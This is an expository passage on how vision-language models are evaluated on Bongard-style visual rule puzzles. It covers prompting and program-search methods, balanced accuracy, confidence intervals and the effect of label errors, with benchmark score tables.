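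For "round objects", Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, wrote a rule about collections of items that suggest abundance or surplus. Wüst and colleagues report that it then answered "Yes" for both queries, getting one right and one wrong. Guessing would give the same score on average, but the model got this score by applying a definite, mistaken rule.

The protocol includes an instruction for the model to check its rule but doesn't enforce it. In another example, the positive images show birthday cakes with candles, and the model's rule was only that candles are present. One of the negatives also has candles, so the rule fails on an image the model had already seen. The rule still gives the right label for any query that has both candles and a cake, or neither. As with "holding" for "carry surfboard", two correct labels don't show that the rule was right.

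Vaishnav and Tammet call their version of this format Deductive Rule Learning:

1. The model studies the twelve support images and summarizes the rule in fewer than 20 words.
2. It receives the summary and the query image, and labels the query.

Accuracy on Bongard-OpenWorld rose to 88.0% for GPT-4o and 86.8% for Gemini 2.0. GPT-4o improved from 66.4% to 82.8% on negative queries and stayed about the same on positive ones. Writing the rule down first seems to have made GPT-4o less likely to accept images that merely resembled the positives.

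The second step, applying the rule, can fail even when the rule is good. Vaishnav and Tammet gave several open models rules written by GPT-4o and asked them only to label the queries. Pixtral 12B labeled 88.0% correctly. Llama-Vision 11B was right on 98.4% of positive queries but only 38.0% of negative ones, so it labeled most images positive whether or not they fit the rule. A low score in the two-step format can therefore come from writing a bad rule or from misapplying a good one, and the only way to tell which is to read the written rule.

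### Turning the images into text first

Vaishnav and Tammet got their best results with a procedure they call Componential Analysis:

1. The model looks at each of the thirteen images separately and fills in a structured description. It covers the setting, people and animals, objects, activities, time of day, weather, colours, textures, mood and any visible text, and ends with a short summary.
2. The model receives the thirteen descriptions, with the support images marked as positive or negative. It derives a rule and labels the query from the text alone.

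| Procedure | GPT-4o, OpenWorld | Gemini 2.0, OpenWorld | GPT-4o, HOI | Gemini 2.0, HOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images in one prompt | 80.0% | 82.2% | 68.5% | 50.8% |
| Rule first, then the query | 88.0% | 86.8% | 71.8% | 61.3% |
| Descriptions first | 92.8% | 93.6% | 77.3% | 74.5% |

The scores of around 93% are slightly above the imprecise human figure of 91% for Bongard-OpenWorld, but the human figure comes from the 200 test problems, while the model scores come from the first 250 problems in the dataset. Each of those 250 problems supplied one positive and one negative query, for 500 in total. Even if all 500 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o would run from about 90.5% to 95%.

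The 93% is also not comparable to the score of a model that answered a single prompt, because the descriptive procedure uses fourteen model calls, including a separate one for each photograph, and the model that finally answers sees no images. The fair comparison for a single direct prompt is the 80–82% that the same two models scored on the same 500 queries. Text-only models could also do the final step of the descriptive procedure using descriptions written by GPT-4o, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 92.0% this way.

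The procedure also suits some rules better than others. The description form covers the shape of each object, so the word "round" is likely to appear. Vaishnav and Tammet acknowledge that geometric rules that are hard to put into words may be lost when images are converted to text. The procedure suits Bongard-OpenWorld well because most of its rules began as fragments of image captions.

### Drawing new examples

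In a newer test, the model must produce images that follow a rule. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, October 2026) introduced this test along with Bongard-Forge100k, a benchmark of 108,797 problems made of simple computer-drawn shapes. Of these problems, 86,000 are for training, 19,297 test familiar rules on new images, and 3,500 test new combinations of rules.

There are 62 basic rules, such as "more outlined than filled objects", and 24 combinations that never appear in training. Each rule comes with a small program that checks whether a scene follows it. In a problem that combines two rules, the hard negatives follow one and break the other.

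Models face three tasks:

- Choose the rule from a list.
- Explain the rule in their own words, with a small language model as the judge.
- Write a program that draws six scenes that follow a rule and six that break it. The model receives the rule in words and doesn't see the puzzle.

Xu and colleagues ran each drawing program with five random seeds and used the checker to count the correct scenes. A program that crashed scored zero.

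The researchers also trained four small open models on these tasks in three stages. They first trained the models to recognize and explain rules, then added program writing, and finally rewarded programs whose scenes passed the checker. The table compares one of these models, the three-billion-parameter UniLIP, with two commercial models that did not have this training.

| Task | GPT-6-Sol | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | UniLIP before training | UniLIP after training |
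|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule, familiar | 68.8% | 31.0% | 64.1% | 85.0% |
| Choose the rule, new combinations | 84.1% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 66.0% |
| Explain the rule, familiar | 21.3% | 10.4% | 4.8% | 24.6% |
| Explain the rule, new combinations | 5.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 16.5% |
| Draw correct scenes, familiar | 85.4% | 30.4% | 2.9% | 71.0% |
| Draw correct scenes, new combinations | 83.4% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 38.4% |

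"Familiar" and "new" are relative to the training set, so the distinction means little for the two commercial models. The drawing scores of the commercial and trained models are also not strictly comparable, because the commercial models received full documentation for the drawing commands, while the trained models had already learned the commands and received short instructions.

A list of options clearly helps a model a great deal. On new combinations, GPT-6-Sol picked the right rule from a list 84.1% of the time but explained it correctly only 5.3% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the grading. The judge agreed with people on 94% of 400 sampled answers, but a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with them about as often, because nearly all the explanations were wrong.

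A program that runs but ignores the rule could get a drawing score close to 50%, because half of the scenes are supposed to break the rule and most arbitrary scenes break any specific rule. After training, about 54% of UniLIP's programs for new combinations ran, and roughly 71% of the scenes from those programs were correct. That 71% is better than arbitrary drawing, but much less impressive than the rise from 0.0% to 38.4% suggests. The result is also based on only 24 prompts, one per new combination.

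Because the model is told the rule, the drawing task tests only whether it can apply one. Xu and colleagues therefore also had the trained UniLIP infer the rule from the images and then draw from its own wording. On 1,000 problems with familiar rules, the share of correct scenes fell from 79.4% with the official rule to 38.7% with the model's own. On 1,000 problems with new combinations, it fell from 50.1% to 21.2%.

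## How balanced accuracy scores the answers

A yes-or-no answer to a query image has four possible outcomes. If the query is positive, "yes" is a true positive (TP) and "no" is a false negative (FN). If the query is negative, "no" is a true negative (TN) and "yes" is a false positive (FP). Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares that the model gets right on each side:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}, \qquad \text{BA} = \frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2}$$

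TPR is the true-positive rate and TNR the true-negative rate. Suppose a model answers one positive and one negative query in each of 60 problems, and says yes far too often:

| | Model says yes | Model says no | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 positive queries | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| 60 negative queries | 48 | 12 | 20% |

A model that answers 90% of the queries in one class correctly and 20% in the other has a balanced accuracy of (90% + 20%) / 2 = 55%. With 60 positive and 60 negative queries, its plain accuracy is also 55%, since 66 of its 120 answers are correct. The two measures always agree when there are equally many positive and negative queries, because each class then makes up half of the total.

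A model that ignores the images and answers yes with a fixed probability $q$ has an expected true-positive rate of $q$ and a true-negative rate of $1 - q$, so its expected balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50% for any $q$. Scores look better than they are because the useful part of the scale starts at 50%. A model that labels a share $k$ of the queries correctly and guesses yes or no with equal probability on the rest scores $(1 + k)/2$ on average. It would score 55% if $k$ were 10%, and 70% if $k$ were 40%.

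### Unequal numbers of queries

Balanced accuracy matters more when one kind of query is more common. Ogata and colleagues use it because each of their synthetic Gavagai problems has two positive and six negative queries. A model that always answers no gets six of the eight right, for a plain accuracy of 75%. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 0% on the positive queries and 100% on the negative ones. Each positive query therefore counts three times as much as each negative one.

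The usual reference for the measure is Brodersen, Ong and colleagues (2010), in *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution*. They were concerned that a biased classifier can look good on an unbalanced test set, and that a single accuracy figure gives no idea of its own uncertainty. Their solution to the second problem is to calculate a probability distribution for the balanced accuracy. If every value of each rate is equally likely beforehand, the counts give

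$$\text{TPR} \sim \text{Beta}(TP + 1,\, FN + 1), \qquad \text{TNR} \sim \text{Beta}(TN + 1,\, FP + 1)$$

where Beta is a standard distribution for an unknown proportion. The distribution of the balanced accuracy is that of the average of the two. For the model with 54 and 12 correct answers, 95% of it lies between about 48% and 61%. There is roughly a 93% chance that the model is better than guessing, which most researchers would not accept as proof.

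### What it adds on the three benchmarks

Wüst and colleagues use balanced accuracy throughout their work on vision-language programs. They tested 166 problems from Bongard-HOI (one per test rule), 200 from Bongard-OpenWorld and 60 from Bongard-RWR. The example problems they print from all three datasets each have one positive and one negative query. If every problem does, the totals are 332, 400 and 120 queries, and their single-run scores are consistent with these totals. For example, a score of 47.5% on Bongard-RWR is 57 correct answers out of 120.

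Balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy on these three benchmarks, as long as the model answers every query. The two differ on COCOLogic, another dataset in the same study, where some tasks have fewer than the intended ten queries per side.

Balanced accuracy can also keep missing answers from inflating a score. In one of the extra experiments by Wüst and colleagues, Qwen3-VL got stuck in its reasoning and gave no final answer in over 60% of cases. Suppose a model says yes to all 60 positive queries and to 20 negative ones, and gives no final answer to the other 40 negatives. If the researcher drops the missing answers, plain accuracy is 60 out of 80, or 75%, while balanced accuracy is still 50%.

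This protection is limited. If the unanswered queries are mainly hard ones, dropping them raises both measures. If the scoring program treats anything other than "yes" as a no, the 40 missing answers count as correct negatives, and balanced accuracy rises to 83%. The safest choice is to count missing answers as wrong and report how many there were.

Because each class has the same number of queries, older plain accuracy figures on Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld are on the same scale as these newer scores, but the tests were different. SNAIL, for example, was trained on Bongard-OpenWorld's own problems, and Wu and colleagues think their few-shot learners acquired the necessary reasoning from that training. The models of Wüst and colleagues weren't trained this way and had to write down a rule before answering.

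The mix of problems can also differ. The human average of 91.4% on Bongard-HOI weights the four test splits equally. But when one problem is chosen per rule, 102 of the 166 problems come from the split with familiar actions and objects, where people scored lowest. Weighting the human scores by this mix gives about 89%, if the chosen problems are typical of their splits.

### What one number hides

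A rule that is too broad and a rule that is too narrow can get the same balanced accuracy. If the correct rule is "carry surfboard", a model that infers "a surfboard" accepts nearly every query, while a model that infers "carrying a surfboard across sand" rejects people who carry one across a street. The table compares three models with the same balanced accuracy. Its last column gives the possible share of problems in which a model labels both queries correctly.

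| Model | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules too broad | 90% | 20% | 55% | 10–20% |
| Rules too narrow | 20% | 90% | 55% | 10–20% |
| No bias | 55% | 55% | 55% | 10–55% |

The first two models need opposite corrections, but the 55% score doesn't show this. Reporting both rates would show it and requires only one extra number.

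Getting both of a problem's queries right is a stricter test. The share of problems where a model does so can't be higher than the lower of TPR and TNR, or lower than $\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$. With all images in one prompt, GPT-4o scored 80.0% on Bongard-OpenWorld, the average of 93.6% on positive queries and 66.4% on negative ones. It therefore labelled both queries correctly in between 60% and 66% of the problems.

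This measure gives no credit for answering yes to everything. On the round-objects problem, where Wüst and colleagues saw Qwen3-VL answer yes to both queries, balanced accuracy gives half credit and this stricter measure gives none. Its drawback is that the score for guessing depends on how the model guesses. Always answering yes gets 0%, while flipping a coin for each query gets 25%, so the score is best reported alongside the two rates.

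Even two correct labels don't prove that the model found the right rule. Suppose a model finds the right rule in 30% of problems and labels every query in them correctly, while in the other 70% its rule does no better than a coin flip. Its balanced accuracy would be 65%. The table shows the probability that this model had the right rule when it labelled every query in a problem correctly.

| Queries per problem | Chance that the rule was right |
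|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 4 | 87% |

More queries per problem clearly help. Wüst and colleagues used four per problem in their experiment with larger support sets. But this calculation is optimistic, because many wrong rules, such as "holding" when the correct rule is "carry surfboard", do much better than chance.

The score on a problem can depend as much on which negative query is used as on the rule. Given 20 support images for "carry surfboard", InternVL3-14B wrote that the activity involves walking with a surfboard or surfing on one, at a beach or in the ocean. That rule wrongly accepts a negative query of someone riding a wave but correctly rejects one of someone standing beside a board, so it can score 50% with the first query and 100% with the second.

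### How much a score could change with other problems

A different set of 60 problems would give a somewhat different score even if the model stayed the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For $n$ independent right-or-wrong answers with an average score of $s$, the standard error and the 95% interval are

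$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1 - s)}{n}}, \qquad s \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

For 120 answers to the 60 Bongard-RWR problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/120} \approx 0.046$, so the 95% margin is about 9 percentage points either way. A model that scores 57% could well be guessing.

The two answers within a problem may not be independent, because they depend on the same support images and often on the same written rule. A model that understands a problem will tend to get both queries right. If its two answers were always right or wrong together, 60 problems would provide only 60 pieces of information instead of 120:

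| Benchmark | Problems | Margin if the two answers are independent | Margin if they are right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-RWR | 60 | ±8.9 points | ±12.7 points |
| Bongard-HOI | 166 | ±5.4 points | ±7.6 points |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | 200 | ±4.9 points | ±6.9 points |

The dependence can also shrink the margin of error. A model that says yes to everything gets exactly one query right in every problem, so it scores 50% on any set of problems, with no sampling error. The model with rates of 90% and 20% has a weaker bias toward yes, and its margin on 60 problems is about ±6 points if its answers are independent. The ±9 points are therefore a reasonable guide for a model near 50% with little bias, but not for every model at that score.

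Bongard-RWR's 60 problems can fairly be treated as the full set rather than a sample if the question is only how a model did on those 60. But most papers are meant to support conclusions about abstract visual rules in general, and then the choice of problems matters.

### Why more runs don't solve this

Wüst and colleagues averaged each of their main scores over three runs, because a model that samples its words at random can answer differently each time. Averaging reduces this randomness but doesn't add any problems. Miller separates the two sources of error:

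$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of runs, $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and $V_{\text{questions}}$ is the variance due to differences in question difficulty. Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. This makes $V_{\text{questions}} = 1/12$ and $V_{\text{runs}} = 1/6$. For 120 independent queries, the margin is ±8.9 points with one run and ±6.7 with three. More runs can't reduce it below ±5.2.

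Treating the three runs as 360 independent answers gives a margin of ±5.2 points, which would actually require infinitely many runs. The mistake is worse for a model that gives nearly the same answers every time, since the second and third runs then add little information. The spread between runs is also a poor substitute for an error bar, because it can be tiny even when a different set of problems would change the score by many points.

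Switching off the model's randomness doesn't help either. Wüst and colleagues did this in a second set of tests, where the model always chose its most likely next word. In Miller's example, the model would then always get a question right if it had answered it correctly 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it had answered it correctly 40% of the time. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the margin is ±8.9 points again.

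A better way to get an error bar is to resample whole problems:

1. Draw 60 problems at random from the 60, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep both queries and all repeated answers of each drawn problem together, and calculate the balanced accuracy.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

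This keeps related answers together, so the interval has roughly the right width whether they rise and fall together or offset each other. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples groups in this way. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for questions that share a passage made the standard error three times larger.

Sometimes the unit to resample should be larger than a single problem. Ogata and colleagues resample groups of problems whose positive example has the same combination of attributes. Bongard-RWR+ would need something similar, since its 5,400 problems come from only 54 source problems and reuse the same images many times. Treating the problems as independent would give a margin of error of about ±1 point for scores near 50%, which is far too small if a model tends to either solve or fail all the problems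 that share a rule.

### Comparing two models

The margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is larger than for either score, because both scores contain error. With 60 problems and scores near 50%, it is about ±12.6 points if the errors are unrelated. When both models answer the same queries, a researcher can get a smaller margin by calculating the difference on each query and averaging those differences, because difficulty shared by both models cancels out. If the models' scores on individual queries have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about ±8.9 points.

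This also applies to two methods that use the same model, such as direct prompting and program search. Readers cannot do this calculation from the averages alone, so publishing the individual answers is worthwhile.

When a ranking covers many models, some differences will look large by chance. Chandrahas re-examined a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 possible comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. The correction was cautious because answers to individual questions weren't public. However, the Bongard tests have at most 400 queries, far fewer than MMLU. Reducing the margin of error to ±2 points near 50% would take about 1,200 problems, even if the answers were independent.

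### The effect of wrong labels

Sampling error can push a score up or down. Wrong query labels mostly pull it towards 50%. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random, and $b$ is the score that the model would get with correct labels. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is correct, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

$$b_{\text{observed}} = b(1 - e) + (1 - b)e$$

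| Score with correct labels | 2% of labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 69.2% | 68% | 66% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 86% | 82% |
| 100% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Wrong labels leave the score for guessing unchanged and lower the best models' scores the most. The gap between two models is multiplied by $1 - 2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so a 10-point lead becomes 8 points when a tenth of the labels are wrong. The order of the models stays the same, apart from random variation. The same property is used in training. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that a learner can minimize balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy, from wrongly labelled data without knowing how many labels are wrong.

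The simple formula holds for balanced accuracy only when there are as many positive queries as negative ones. If each problem has two positives and six negatives, flipping 10% of all labels moves more negatives into the small positive group than positives into the large negative group. A quarter of the queries labeled positive would then actually be negative, and a perfect model would score about 86% instead of 90%.

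For Bongard-OpenWorld, the examples documented by Wüst and colleagues include three query labels that look wrong, or 0.75% of the 400. If these were the only errors, they would lower a true score of 90% by about 0.6 points. The real share of wrong labels, $e$, is unknown, but high scores limit how large it can be, because even a perfect model can't be expected to score above $1 - e$. Gemini 2.0 reached 93.6% on queries from the first 250 problems in the dataset, so if the errors are random, no more than roughly 6% of those labels can be wrong, give or take a couple of points for sampling error.

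Real labelling errors are not entirely random, though, and an error can favour one kind of answer. In the Buddha statue problem, for example, a loose rule gets credit that the correct rule doesn't. Many errors of this kind could change the order of the models as well as the gaps between them. The formula also leaves out wrong labels among the support images, which can change the rule that a model learns.

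## What vision-language models score, and what program search adds

Wüst and colleagues tested five open models from 2025 on all three benchmarks. With direct prompting, a model saw the twelve support images, wrote a rule, and applied it to each query. The researchers also combined each model with a program search, a method they call Vision-Language Programs. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over three runs.

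| Model | HOI, direct | HOI, search | OpenWorld, direct | OpenWorld, search | RWR, direct | RWR, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 60.5% | 77.7% | 59.2% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 53.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 66.9% | 74.3% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 59.8% | 69.4% | 58.6% | 59.4% | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 68.8% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 49.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.0% | 74.5% | 68.5% | 66.3% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
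| Average | 64.3% | 72.9% | 63.0% | 64.2% | 50.1% | 53.3% |

The paper's description of the set-up lists the fourth model as Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters. The results table lists it with 7 billion, and the discussion includes it among the smaller models, so 7 billion is probably right.

With direct prompting, the models scored 59.8–69.0% on Bongard-HOI, 58.6–68.5% on Bongard-OpenWorld and 46.4–55.8% on Bongard-RWR. The Bongard-RWR scores are all consistent with guessing. On Bongard-HOI the models did better than guessing, but none reached 71%, the score on the full test set of a simple method that compares average CLIP features and forms no rule.

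### How the program search works

With direct prompting, the model has to look at the images, find the rule and check it, all in one answer. Vision-Language Programs leave only the looking to the model:

1. **List the vocabulary.** The model sees the support images and lists objects, properties and actions that seem notable, using a separate prompt for each kind. For Bongard-HOI the prompts request ten objects, five properties and ten actions. The prompts don't say which images are positive.
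2. **Describe each image.** The model goes through the images one at a time and describes them using only words from its lists. One prompt covers objects and their properties, and another covers actions and the objects involved. A photograph of a birthday cake might become `[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]`.
3. **Define the possible programs.** A grammar specifies how to combine these words into small programs that return true or false for an image. It includes tests such as "this object is present" or "someone is doing this action with this object", and the operators "and", "or" and "not".
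4. **Search.** An ordinary search algorithm builds programs for ten seconds, trying those with higher weights first. It runs each one on the twelve descriptions and compares the results with the labels.
5. **Label the queries.** The model describes each query image with the same word lists, and the winning program returns the label.

The search ranks programs by how many of the twelve support images they label correctly, and it breaks ties in favor of the program with the highest prior weight.

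Program search therefore checks each rule against the negatives as part of its procedure, whereas a model prompted directly can ignore an instruction to do so. But the check relies on the model's descriptions, so if the model fails to mention the candles in one photograph, the search treats that photograph as having none.

### How the search weights words

A program's prior weight $W(p)$ is the product of the weights of all the grammar rules used to build it. The grammar's structural parts have uniform weights. The words from the model's lists have weights that depend on where they occur:

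$$w(e) = \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{N_{\text{pos}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{pos}}$ and $n_{\text{neg}}$ are the numbers of positive and negative images whose descriptions contain the word $e$, and $N_{\text{pos}}$ is the number of positive images. The first fraction is high when the word appears in most of the positive descriptions, and the second is high when it is rare in the negative ones.

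Suppose the word "round" appears in the descriptions of all six positives and one negative. Its weight is

$$w(\text{round}) = \frac{6}{6} \cdot \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

A word that appears in three positive and three negative images, such as "white", gets $\frac{3}{6} \cdot \frac{3}{6} = 0.25$. A word that appears in no positive image gets 0.01 instead of zero, so the search can still use it, for example after "not".

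Adding "white" to a program about "round" multiplies its weight by 0.25 or less, so shorter programs usually win ties. The Bongard solver of Depeweg and colleagues similarly favors short rules.

The word weights make little difference. When Wüst and colleagues compared them with equal weights for every word, the average score across five datasets changed by between −0.9 and +1.1 points, depending on the model. This is unsurprising because the weights affect only ties and the order in which the search tries programs.

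In a November 2025 version, Wüst and colleagues described the weights as probabilities. The later version leaves them unnormalized, because normalizing would penalize word categories with longer lists. Both versions report the same main results, so this may be a correction to the description rather than a change to the method.

### "Round objects", from images to program

Under direct prompting, Qwen3-VL decided that the rule of the "round objects" problem from Bongard-RWR was about abundance.

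For the program search, the same model first listed notable objects and properties, including the property "round". It then described each image with those words. A doughnut in a positive image might become `[doughnut, round]`, and a notebook in a negative one might become `[notebook, rectangular]`.

The search can now build a program in a few steps. It needs something that returns true or false, and `exists_property` does, given a description and a property. The function `get_objects` supplies the description, and "round" is one of the available properties. The result is

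`(exists_property (get_objects IMG) round)`

which returns true if the description of the image contains any round object. It labelled both queries correctly.

Qwen3-VL could evidently recognize round things, even though it didn't produce the rule when prompted for it directly. But the program is less precise than the rule, since it would accept a photograph of a notebook if the model's output also included a round coffee cup next to it.

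### Gains and losses by benchmark

The search helped most on Bongard-HOI, where all five models improved, by 8.7 points on average. InternVL3-8B gained 17.2 points and went from second-worst to best.

One reason may be that the programming language suits this benchmark well. Every rule in Bongard-HOI pairs an action with an object, and the language has a function, `exists_action_with_object`, that tests for such pairs. Wüst and colleagues also requested ten actions for Bongard-HOI but only three for Bongard-OpenWorld. The direct prompt also mentions objects, properties and actions, but it doesn't favour this kind of rule.

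Even with the search, the average score is 72.9%, only slightly above the score from the simple comparison of averages. People would score about 89% on this mix of problems.

On Bongard-OpenWorld, the average gain was 1.2 points. Both Qwen models got worse, and Qwen3-VL had the best score, 68.5%, with direct prompting. Wüst and colleagues attribute this to the faulty labels described earlier.

On Bongard-RWR, four of the five models improved, and the average gain was 3.2 points. With only 60 problems, no model's gain is clearly larger than sampling error, and the best score, 58.3%, is consistent with guessing.

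The paper's headline figures make these gains look larger than they are. Wüst and colleagues report average improvements of up to 13.5 points across five datasets, but those averages include CLEVR-Hans3, a set of three tasks with computer-rendered solids, where the search raised scores by 16 to 40 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained an average of 9.4 points across all five datasets, but its average change on the three Bongard benchmarks was about zero.

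Wüst and colleagues repeated the tests with the models' randomness switched off. The search raised scores by an average of 9.2 points on Bongard-HOI, 2.3 on Bongard-OpenWorld and 1.7 on Bongard-RWR, so the improvement on Bongard-HOI seems reliable. Individual Bongard-RWR scores changed much more. With the search, InternVL3-8B fell from 53.9% to 42.5%, while Qwen3-VL rose slightly, from 58.3% to 60.0%.

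### The same descriptions without the search

The gains could come from the structured descriptions rather than the search. To check this, Wüst and colleagues gave the models labeled text descriptions of the twelve images and asked for a rule in words. The models then applied that rule to descriptions of the queries.

The table gives averages for four of the models. It leaves out Qwen3-VL, which often got stuck in its reasoning and gave no final answer.

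| Method | HOI | OpenWorld | RWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from the images | 63.1% | 61.6% | 48.7% |
| Rule from the descriptions | 61.5% | 57.1% | 51.8% |
| Program search over the descriptions | 72.6% | 63.6% | 52.1% |

On Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld, the descriptions alone made the models slightly worse on average, so the improvement came from the search. Wüst and colleagues draw this conclusion for their datasets in general, but it doesn't fit Bongard-RWR. There, the descriptions worked almost as well without the search as with it, though all of these scores are close to guessing.

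This seems to conflict with the results of Vaishnav and Tammet, who raised GPT-4o's score on Bongard-OpenWorld from 80.0% to 92.8% by having it describe the images first. But their descriptions covered everything from the setting to the mood, while those of Wüst and colleagues could use only the listed words, about 25 per problem.

A short list of standard words is ideal for a search, which checks whether exactly the same word applies to several images. A language model can recognize that "gripping" and "holding" mean much the same thing, and such short descriptions leave out details it could use. GPT-4o is also probably a much stronger reasoner than these four models. So the experiment shows that the search makes better use of these descriptions, but not that it would beat a strong model reasoning over richer ones.

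### Longer searches and more support images

Giving the search more time doesn't necessarily help. Wüst and colleagues tried different time limits in a single run and found that the method already did well with very short searches. Longer searches tended to overfit, finding programs that matched the support images but did worse on the queries.

This follows from the ranking. A longer search reaches more complicated programs, and even a contrived program that gets all twelve labels right ranks above any program that gets eleven. For example, about 24 of 100,000 unrelated programs would match all twelve labels by chance, at the rate of 1 in 4,096 calculated earlier for unrelated properties.

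If one mistake in the model's descriptions makes the correct program fail on a support image, any of these accidental programs will outrank it. Wüst and colleagues suggest choosing the time limit on a separate set of validation problems. Another option would be to let a much simpler program rank first despite one error.

More support images also reduce the number of accidental matches. With 20, the expected number in this example falls from 24 to about 0.1.

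Wüst and colleagues increased the number of support images from 20 to 100 on Bongard-HOI, COCOLogic (a set of logical rules about photographs) and CLEVR-Hans3. With more images, accuracy averaged over the five models rose with program search but stayed flat or fell with direct prompting. They did not run this experiment on Bongard-OpenWorld or Bongard-RWR.

The difference may be partly due to how the models receive the images. In direct prompting, the model has to attend to 100 photographs in one prompt, which Wüst and colleagues think leads to overly abstract rules. The search method describes each photograph separately, so the quality of the descriptions should stay about the same as the number of photographs grows.

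The cost is more model calls. Wüst and colleagues estimate the running time as

$$T \approx t_{\text{model}} \cdot N_{\text{images}} \cdot N_{\text{functions}} + B_{\text{search}}$$

where $t_{\text{model}}$ is the time for one call, $N_{\text{functions}}$ is the number of description prompts per image and $B_{\text{search}}$ is the time limit for the search. With two prompts per image, twelve support images need 24 calls and 100 need 200. Direct prompting is faster, at 6 to 21 seconds per problem.

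### Missing words and missing relations

The search can't find a rule if the model leaves a necessary word off its lists. Wüst and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the lists contained the words in the official rules. The lists were least complete for Bongard-RWR, the benchmark with the lowest scores.

On CLEVR-Hans3, InternVL3-8B included "small" and "large" in its list of words but often left them out when describing individual objects, perhaps because size depends on what else is in the picture. Adding functions that directly query relative size improved the results substantially. Some of Bongard's rules are also about size, including the one for BP #2.

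The description prompt may itself cause omissions. In one of its examples, a table and a cup are visible and on the object list, but the correct answer leaves them out because neither has any of the listed properties. A model that followed this example closely would omit objects that the rule depends on.

On Bongard-RWR, the program also couldn't parse 27% of Kimi-VL's action lists, typically because the model kept repeating items without closing the list. An automatic step repaired these lists, but the repaired versions were often less informative and could contain things that weren't in the image.

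Spatial rules are harder because the standard language has no functions for relations between objects. It can test for a triangle and a circle, but not for a triangle above a circle, so it cannot express the rule of BP #36. InternVL3-8B also failed to find this rule when prompted directly.

Wüst and colleagues gave GPT-5 the language and ten of the images from BP #36, and asked it for five new functions. GPT-5 suggested several spatial ones, including `above` and `below`. The search then solved BP #36 with the program `(below IMG circle triangle)`, and BP #37 with `(above IMG triangle circle)`. The result is promising but small, since the two problems have the same rule.

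### The comparison with GPT-5

Wüst and colleagues also report that program search beat GPT-5 in a comparison on COCOLogic and CLEVR-Hans3, with one run per model. They didn't run this comparison on any of the three Bongard benchmarks.

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 78.5% on COCOLogic and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3. The chat version of GPT-5, which doesn't reason at length, scored 81.8% and 68.3% with program search. GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and program search scored 84.3% and 70.0%.

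These differences are too small to show which system is most accurate. CLEVR-Hans3 has three tasks with twenty queries each, so the three scores correspond to 39, 41 and 42 correct answers out of 60. The difference in computation is clearer on COCOLogic, where the chat version with program search used about 17,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with about 116,000 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

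### Programs fitted to Bongard's drawings

In February 2026, Langenfeld and colleagues combined models and programs in a different way. Their programs work on the pixels of Bongard's original drawings, so they can measure things that are hard to put into words.

BP #11, for example, contrasts elongated figures with compact ones. A program could measure a figure's compactness with a common formula, $4\pi A/P^2$, where $A$ is the area and $P$ the perimeter. A circle scores 1, a square about 0.79, and a rectangle four times as long as it is wide about 0.50. But it isn't obvious which score should separate elongated figures from compact ones.

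Langenfeld and colleagues leave this number open and fit it to the images:

1. The model receives a proposed rule and labelled images, and writes ten Python programs for the rule. It can leave thresholds and other numbers as parameters, with a range of plausible values for each.
2. Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings in few attempts, tries 15 settings and keeps those that classify the labelled images best.
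3. If a program still makes mistakes, the model revises it once and the fitting starts again.
4. If at least one program gets 90% of the labelled images right, the best programs vote on each new image. Otherwise, the model labels the image by reasoning in words.

In the first of two tests of this method, the model received the correct rule and five labelled images from each side, and had to label the remaining two. In the second, it received all twelve images without the rule. The model proposed twelve rules, and the procedure above chose among them.

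| Model and method | Rule given: images labelled correctly | Rule not given: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, words only | 77.5% | 24 |
| GPT-4o, programs only | 72.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, both | 79.0% | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, words only | 83.5% | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, programs only | 82.1% | not tested |
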